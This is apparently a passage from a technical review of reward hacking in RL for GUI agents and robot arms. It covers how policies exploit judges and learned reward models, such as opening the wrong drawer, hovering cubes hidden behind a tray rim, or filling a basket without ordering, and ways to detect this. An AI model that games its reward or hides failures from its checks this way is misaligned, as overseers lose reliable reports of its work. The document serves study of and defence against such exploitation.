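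Inspecting the machine takes many tokens. Qwen3.6 used about 3,000 tokens per attempt to judge two screenshots and an average of about 139,000 for the full procedure. The median for the full procedure was only about 26,000, because a few difficult checks used much of the total. In RL, the system has to repeat the inspection for every attempt, and ZeroGUI makes 64 attempts at each task.

### Why these runs fall short of Grade A

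None of these GUI training runs provides Grade A evidence of exploitation. The ZeroGUI and Interactive Reward Agent experiments both had scripts that could identify failed attempts, but the published results don't pair the scripts' verdicts with the judge's before and after training. We therefore can't tell whether or when a gap opened between judged and scripted success.

Other reported improvements are harder to interpret. *WebGym* (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B on web tasks and raised success on its own test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. The agent learns to imitate the attempts that the reward marks as successful, and the rest are discarded, so a failure wrongly marked as a success becomes an example to copy. The improvement counts as evidence against exploitation only if the test scores are independent of the training reward.

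The same caution applies to DigiRL. Hu and colleagues report that DigiRL, trained first on stored attempts and then on new ones, reached 67.2% success on a set of Android tasks. They call it a pioneer in using VLMs to judge whether GUI tasks are complete. In Shi and colleagues' replay, its judge accepted few failed attempts as successes, but those recordings came from other agents.

Some systems also discourage wasteful behaviour that a reward based only on the final result doesn't penalise. *WebGym* filters out attempts in which the agent keeps repeating actions that leave the screen unchanged. According to the survey, MobileRL lowers the reward for unnecessary steps to suppress reward hacking. Such rules make attempts shorter, but they can't replace a reliable check of the result, because an agent can also take fewer steps by skipping a required save.

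Independent checks are especially hard on live websites, where developers usually can't inspect the server's data. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains small VLM agents on such sites, first by imitating a stronger model, then with a group-based algorithm like GRPO. To check a task such as changing an account setting, a researcher could reload the page and inspect it, or ask a person to do so. Either check would provide information that the original screenshots might lack.

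### WebRL and reward models trained on the agent's attempts

Developers can train a reward model on attempts at GUI tasks instead of using a general-purpose VLM. In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained web agents with a curriculum that changes as the agent improves. Hu and colleagues explain that the system collects tasks the agent fails and generates simpler variants. These new tasks have no scripts to check success, so a trained reward model judges it from the final state.

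According to the survey, WebRL trains this reward model on attempts by the current policy, which keeps its training data close to the behaviour it has to judge. If so, the model would be updated during training, and each update could correct false positives the policy had recently found. But the survey doesn't specify how often the model was updated or who labelled the attempts. If the labels came from another judge that made the same errors, more frequent updates wouldn't remove them.

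A curriculum can also make false positives harder to notice. If the reward model's scores determine which tasks count as failures, a task that the agent only appears to complete is removed from the pool of failures, and the system is then unlikely to generate easier versions of it.

Scripted tests show that WebRL produced a working agent. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested the released 8-billion-parameter version on WebArena-Lite, a curated set of web tasks, and measured 38.8% success. A final success rate doesn't measure how many failures the reward model accepted as successes during training, so this result can't be used as evidence of exploitation.

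WebRL's reward model did not transfer to desktop tasks. It rejected nearly every success in a replay by Shi and colleagues, who suggest that its specialisation in web tasks may be part of the reason. A reward model fitted closely to one agent's attempts may need retraining before developers can use it elsewhere.

### Agents that collect their own evidence

Another approach described in the survey, SmartSnap, trains agents both to complete a task and to prove they completed it by capturing screenshots of the result. For example, an agent that has changed a setting could reopen the settings page and capture the new value. A small judge assesses these screenshots instead of the whole attempt.

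A policy that selects the screenshots for its judge can bring hidden evidence onto the screen and send fewer irrelevant images. But it could also learn to capture a form just before the website rejects it, or a document before a later step overwrites it. The screenshot would be genuine but misleading. ZeroGUI avoids this by showing the judge every screenshot.

A developer could test for such behaviour at several points during training by comparing the judge's verdict on the selected screenshots with a scripted check of the final state. The survey's account of SmartSnap describes a possible remedy but provides no graded evidence, because it doesn't include this comparison.

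In ProRe, which the survey also covers, a separate reasoning model decides what to check and another agent carries out the checks in the live environment, so the policy doesn't choose the evidence. The Interactive Reward Agent works similarly. Hu and colleagues report that ProRe improved both the precision of the reward and the success of agents, but they say that keeping judges reliable while a policy trains against them is still an open problem.

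### Progress rewards for GUI agents

A task on a website may take dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end says little about which of them helped. Developers therefore also use progress rewards for GUI agents. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

R = 1[task completed] + λ · φ

where the bracket is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise, φ measures progress at the current step, and λ sets how much progress counts. They warn that too little intermediate reward slows learning, while too much can encourage reward hacking.

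*A Subgoal-driven Framework* introduces a method of this kind called MiRA, which divides a web task into milestones. For an online shop, these might be finding the product, choosing its size and placing the order. Before the agent practises online, MiRA trains a network on stored attempts to estimate the potential Φ in the previous section's shaping formula.

If the progress reward is γΦ(next) − Φ(now) and the potential Φ is set to zero at the end of the episode, an agent can't gain in the long run by collecting milestones without completing the order. The completion reward still needs a reliable check, because if the check accepts a full shopping basket as a completed order, the agent can earn that reward without placing the order.

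## How soon exploitation appears and what reveals it

A shop's order records show whether an agent placed an order or only filled the basket. A developer who checked them regularly during training could see when the reward starts to rise without more completed orders. Few published studies include these checks. Most measure outcomes only at the end of training, or plot the success rate without the rewards that failed attempts earned.

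| Reward model and task | Training budget | First divergence of score and outcome | Exploited or misjudged cue | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues: Robometer, drawer, warm start | 5,040 attempts | First check, after 1,260 attempts | Any drawer opening | Joint readings and control runs |
| Luo and colleagues: Robometer, drawer, demonstrations only | 5,040 attempts | By the end, the only check | Any drawer opening | Joint readings and control runs |
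| Liang and colleagues: RoboReward, bowl | 10,000 steps | No date reported | Handling the wrong object | Comparing success verdicts with real outcomes |
| Gumbsch and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-8B, nut on peg | 100-step attempts, judged at every step | As soon as the reward rises, since success stays at zero | Probably a nut in the gripper | Simulator's success signal |
| Gumbsch and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-8B, lid on pot | About 100 attempts of 30 steps | No date reported | Not described | Position of the arm |
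| Ibarz and colleagues: frozen preference model, Atari | A full run per game | During training | Probably mistimed rewards | Game score |
| ZeroGUI: judge that sees the agent's text | 64 attempts per task | No paired measurements | Unfounded claims of success | Hand labels on the starting policy's attempts |

Only the warm-start drawer runs have checks at fixed intervals that count the exploited failure itself.

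### Growth from the first check

Luo and colleagues tested the warm-start policies after every ten rounds on the same 512 starting situations. The table below averages five runs. Distance is the KL divergence from the starting policy in nats per decision, and each attempt has 75 decisions. The last column comes from control runs that multiplied Robometer's score by the output of a classifier trained on simulator labels.

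| Round | Attempts so far | Distance | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures | Same change in control runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,260 | 0.46 | +1.1 points | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 2,520 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 3,780 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 5,040 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | −0.6 |

Wrong-object failures and successes had both risen by the first check, so these runs show no early phase in which training improved only success. But a rise of 0.7 points is fewer than four attempts out of 512, which a developer watching a single run couldn't have distinguished from chance. Even at round 40, the pooled rise of 3.8 points has an interval of ±3.0.

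The control policies moved slightly farther from the starting policy, to a distance of 2.38, without having more wrong-object failures, so distance alone doesn't explain the increase in those failures.

A small test suggests that exploitation began before the 40 rounds did. The warm start's earlier training included 600 steps in which the policy imitated stored attempts, weighted by Robometer's scores. Those steps raised wrong-object failures from 1 to 7 in a test of 32 attempts.

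### Why steps, attempts and rounds don't share a scale

The bowl task's training run lasts 10,000 steps, or at least 42 attempts of up to 240 steps each. One round of drawer training has 126 attempts and 37,800 steps, so the whole bowl run is about a quarter as long in steps. The bowl policy's success still rose by 35 points under RoboReward and 65 under Robometer.

The two algorithms also changed different things, so training steps in one run can't be compared with steps in the other. The bowl run kept the pretrained policy's weights fixed and learned which starting noise to feed into it, while the drawer run adjusted about 252 million weights.

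Measuring by the number of rewards gives yet another order. In the nut task, the judge returned a verdict at every step, so 51 attempts of 100 steps produced 5,100 verdicts, more than the 5,040 scores in a complete drawer run. A policy can find a judge's error in few attempts if the judge scores every step.

Distance from the starting policy is an imperfect measure of how soon exploitation appears, because it depends on what the policy controls. In the restricted drawer runs, the policy made one choice per attempt among 24 noise sequences and moved about 2.1 nats per attempt on average. In one of those runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64. Full training moved the demonstrations-only policy 2.46 nats per decision, or about 185 per attempt, but raised wrong-object failures by only 10 points. Much of that larger distance presumably comes from small changes in movement that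 don't affect which drawer opens.

### Pretrained policies and policies trained from scratch

The drawer policy trained only on demonstrations already opened the wrong drawer often enough to produce about 18 such failures in the first round of 126 attempts, so further training can reinforce them from the start.

Something similar probably happened with the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues used an algorithm that chooses at each step between an action from an imitation policy and one from the policy in training. The imitation policy had learned from demonstrations, so it could bring the arm to the pick-up, where the judge often reported success too early.

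A policy trained from scratch must first find a state that the reward model overrates, and the time this takes depends on how easily random movements lead there. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained agents on tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In their small grid worlds, agents quickly found the faults by exploring at random. In Reacher, their only task with a robot arm, the agent gets a false bonus of 50 only after it keeps the arm in a small region for 15 consecutive frames, which rarely happens through random movement.

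These faults were written by hand, so the experiments don't show when a policy starts to exploit a learned reward. They do suggest that when a policy is trained from scratch, finding no exploitation early on is weak evidence that none will appear later, because the policy may not yet be skilled enough to reach the states that the reward model scores wrongly.

### A frozen reward doesn't always lead to exploitation

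In the restricted cube-stacking runs by Luo and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the scene. The researchers trained each run's policy with both a near-red and a blue decoy, then tested it with each colour separately.

With the blue decoy, all five policies trained on Robometer stacked the wrong cube less often than before, by 4 to 19 times out of 64, and succeeded 31 to 41 more times. With the near-red decoy, two of the five stacked the wrong cube clearly more often than before. All four policies trained on LIV stacked the wrong cube clearly more often with the blue decoy, but none did with the near-red one.

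No run showed a clear increase with both colours. A developer who tested only with the blue decoy would have found no exploitation of Robometer, and one who tested only with the near-red decoy would have found none of LIV.

The "Frozen" baseline in Opryshko and colleagues' experiments freezes the pretrained policy, not the reward. It measures how well the agent does without further learning, so it doesn't test whether a policy exploits a frozen reward.

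### Better policies can leave harder failures

A judge's error rate can also change during training without any exploitation. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot arm that places a 4-centimetre cube in a tray. It focuses mainly on hovers, failures in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor.

1. A scripted controller makes 100 attempts per round. The policy sets its parameters, such as the height at which the gripper releases the cube.
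2. The simulator determines which attempts succeeded.
3. The system fits the parameters to the successful attempts and starts the next round.
4. A frozen VLM, Qwen3.8-27B, judges the last image of each attempt from a low camera in front of the tray. The researchers only record its verdict, which has no effect on training.

The baselines for this procedure are a controller that never learns and one refitted to all its attempts, good or bad. The table shows averages of 20 runs over five rounds.

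| Measure | No learning | Refit to all attempts | Refit to true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

The unchanged judge accepted half of the improved policy's hovers, up from just under a third. The last row explains the increase. When the cube is below the rim, the front of the tray can hide the gap under the cube.

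Within each height range, the judge accepted a similar share of hovers with and without learning. Below the rim, it accepted 431 of 499 without learning and 82 of 91 after the policy learned from true successes. Above the rim, it accepted 66 of 1,093 without learning and 4 of 84 after. Learning removed most of the high hovers, which the judge usually rejected, so low hovers made up a larger share of those that remained.

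For a particular kind of failure, the share of all attempts that a judge wrongly accepts is

m = b · c

where b is how often the failure occurs and c is the share of those failures that the judge accepts. Here c rose by a factor of 1.6, but b fell by a factor of 9, so m still fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. Exploitation would require m to rise. A developer who tracked only c could mistake this improvement for exploitation, while one who tracked only m would miss that the judge now catches a smaller share of the remaining hovers.

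The size of the effect depends partly on the controller, which uses the same height settings whether or not the gripper lets go. A policy that learns to release cubes from lower down therefore also holds them lower when it fails to release them. Refitting to all attempts, without selecting for success, accounts for 10.3 points of the 18.9-point rise in c. The improved policies produced only 175 hovers in 10,000 attempts, and the interval for the increase is 9.7 to 28.1 points.

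### Simulator state and success curves

Checking the actual state requires a simulator or sensors on the real objects, as well as a definition of each outcome. This is the most reliable of the methods here because it doesn't use the reward model, but it detects only the failures that someone has defined.

The definition of success in the drawer runs hides part of the problem because it includes attempts that open both drawers. Across eight Robometer runs by Luo and colleagues, such attempts rose by 5.1 points and clean successes by 4.8, so about half of the improvement in success came with a second open drawer. With the completion reward, attempts that opened both drawers rose by 3.7 points and clean successes by 10.8.

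The exact threshold for extra opening mattered less. With thresholds from 5 to 50 millimetres, Robometer training produced 7.9 to 10.9 points more wrong-object failures than completion training.

The success rate alone can mislead in either direction. Training with Robometer on the drawer task raised success, so it would not count as reward hacking under the definition of Opryshko and colleagues, which requires performance on the intended task to fall. Success can also fall without reward hacking. Gumbsch and colleagues found that it declined slightly after its peak even with the simulator's true reward, probably because the learning algorithm was unstable.

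An outcome measure can also leak into training. Simulators often stop an attempt when the task is complete, which signals success to the policy. To prevent this, Gumbsch and colleagues ran every attempt to its full length in the simulated comparisons that rewarded the policy only at the end.

### People reviewing high-scoring attempts

Without a simulator, a person can check for exploitation using only stored videos, by watching the attempts that the reward model scores highest. On the drawer task, a few videos would have been enough. Luo and colleagues ranked the 20,992 attempts from the warm start and the policies trained from it.

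| Highest-scoring attempts | Successes | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Top 64 | 23 | 41 | 0 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 156 | 0 |

In a random sample of 16, a reviewer would expect to see about three wrong-object failures.

When successes score slightly higher than the exploited failure, as they did with the demonstrations-only policy, a reviewer who looks only at the highest-scoring attempts might see mostly successes and miss the failure. Labeling a random sample of the starting policy's attempts as well, as the check before training requires, is safer.

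The same approach works on real footage. Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy's 120 trials on the real arm. Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all trials, so even this small set would have been enough for a developer to notice the wrong-drawer problem.

Confirming that the failures have become more common takes more trials. In an earlier real-robot test with 40 trials per policy, the wrong-object rate was 22.5% for the warm start and 37.5% after Robometer training. That difference could be chance. The later comparison, with 120 trials per condition, was large enough to distinguish Robometer from the completion reward.

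Human reviewers share some of the judge's limits. A reviewer given only the low front view of the tray can't see the gap behind the rim, and one given only the final screenshot can't tell whether an agent saved a setting.

### Reward maps

A reward map plots the reward across the states a policy can reach, as Huang and colleagues did with heat maps of game rooms. Making one requires states that can be described by a few numbers, such as a position, and a way to score many of them. A map can show rewards far from the goal even before a policy exploits them.

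The axes of a reward map determine which errors it can show. A map of reward by gripper position may miss an error that depends on which drawer is open, and a map of reward at single moments can't show that a policy is rewarded for doing steps in the wrong order.

A policy can also exploit failures that fall between the mapped states. Guan and colleagues made a coarse map of how often a judge accepted each type of failure from each camera. The map contained no accepted failures for Qwen3.8-27B with the low front view of the tray. In later training with the same judge and view, hovers made up 81% of the accepted failures.

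All the hovers used for that part of the map had been above the rim. The researchers then produced hovers at both heights in 40 scenes. The judge accepted none of the 160 above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. The researchers recommend keeping test cases close to the boundary between failure and success, where a small physical difference changes the outcome.

### A second camera or a second judge

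A second camera helps when the first one doesn't show whether the task succeeded. Adding one removed the corridor of misplaced gripper positions in the student project on reaching, and a level or overhead view might expose some of the low hovers.

Other views also cause errors. Across the judges that Guan and colleagues tested, false acceptances of hovers were most common with an oblique camera. With the low front camera, judges more often accepted cubes lying on the table behind the goal. Requiring acceptance from both views would catch failures that judges accept from only one, but would also reject more real successes.

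The wrong drawer was visible, so an extra camera would not have helped. A second judge might not have helped either. RoboReward and Robometer both gave high scores to wrong-object failures, and training on either made these failures more common. Both are fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL models on robot videos, so they may have acquired the same weakness. A judge is more useful as a check if it makes different errors from the one used for training, even if it is no more accurate overall.

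### Disagreement within the model

Some checks, such as the votes in ZeroGUI and the consistency check in Robo-Dopamine, test whether a model's own answers agree with each other. They need no labels, but they miss errors that the model makes consistently.

Guan and colleagues asked judges separate questions about what the image showed, including whether the gripper was holding the cube. Some judges reported a grasp and still accepted the attempt. The researchers used logistic regression to measure how a reported grasp affected acceptance, with a negative weight meaning that it made acceptance less likely. On the tray task, the weight was −1.47 for Claude Opus 5.5 and −0.05 for GPT-6 Astra, whose interval included zero. An ideal observer's weight would be about −0.5 to −0.6.

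A developer could reject attempts when the judge's answers to extra questions conflict with the verdict. This would catch only failures that someone had thought to ask about, and only if the judge answers those questions correctly.

Opryshko and colleagues look for conflict between new rewards and what the agent has learned so far.

1. The agent starts with data that contain no exploitation, and learns to predict rewards from them.
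2. If a new reward differs from the prediction by more than a threshold, the system trains two copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores both copies with the agent's current estimates of future reward.
4. It discards the new experience if the copy that learned from it scores lower.

On four grid worlds and three simulated movement tasks, with ten runs each, agents trained with this method had true performance comparable to that of agents trained on the correct reward. Ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards.

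If each copy's estimated score is within ε of its true performance and the system accepts the new experience, the copy that used it can be at most 2ε worse than the copy that didn't, because each estimate can be off by up to ε.

For a frozen visual reward, a small ε may be hard to achieve. In the drawer task, the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer gave those attempts high scores. An agent that learned to predict rewards from these data would predict high rewards for opening the wrong drawer, so later wrong-object failures would match its predictions. The method would need starting data that excluded such failures.

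### Accuracy on stored attempts

Developers most often test a reward model on labelled recordings held out from its training. Better results on these tests can coincide with better policy learning. Liang and colleagues trained three versions of Robometer on simulated data, and the version that best ranked stored attempts by quality also led to the fastest policy learning on both tasks tested.

However, a small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Luo and colleagues cite this result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), which states it in terms of regret, or how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

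A reward model can have a small average error even when a policy that maximizes its reward has large regret. Suppose one recording in 1,000 shows a particular failure that the model scores 1 instead of 0, and every other score is correct. The average error is 0.001, but a policy that always produces that failure gets the maximum learned reward and no true reward, so its regret is as large as possible.

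In general, let D(τ) be how common a rollout τ is in the test data and ε the reward model's average error there. The average error on the trained policy's rollouts is then at most

ε · max π(τ)/D(τ)

where the second factor is the largest increase in the frequency of any rollout. In the example it is 1,000. If the test data never include the failure, D(τ) is 0 and the formula sets no limit.

This is a reason to test on the starting policy's own attempts. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the earlier formula for training with a drift penalty implies that no attempt can become more than exp(1/β) times as common as it was under the starting policy. That factor is about 7.4 for β = 0.5 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Accuracy on the starting policy's attempts therefore limits the damage only if the penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting one.

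The choice of accuracy measure matters even with the right data. In the restricted drawer runs with Robometer, Luo and colleagues correlated two measurements made before training with the later change in wrong-object failures. The correlation was only .10 for the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures, but .80 for the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the average over all attempts.
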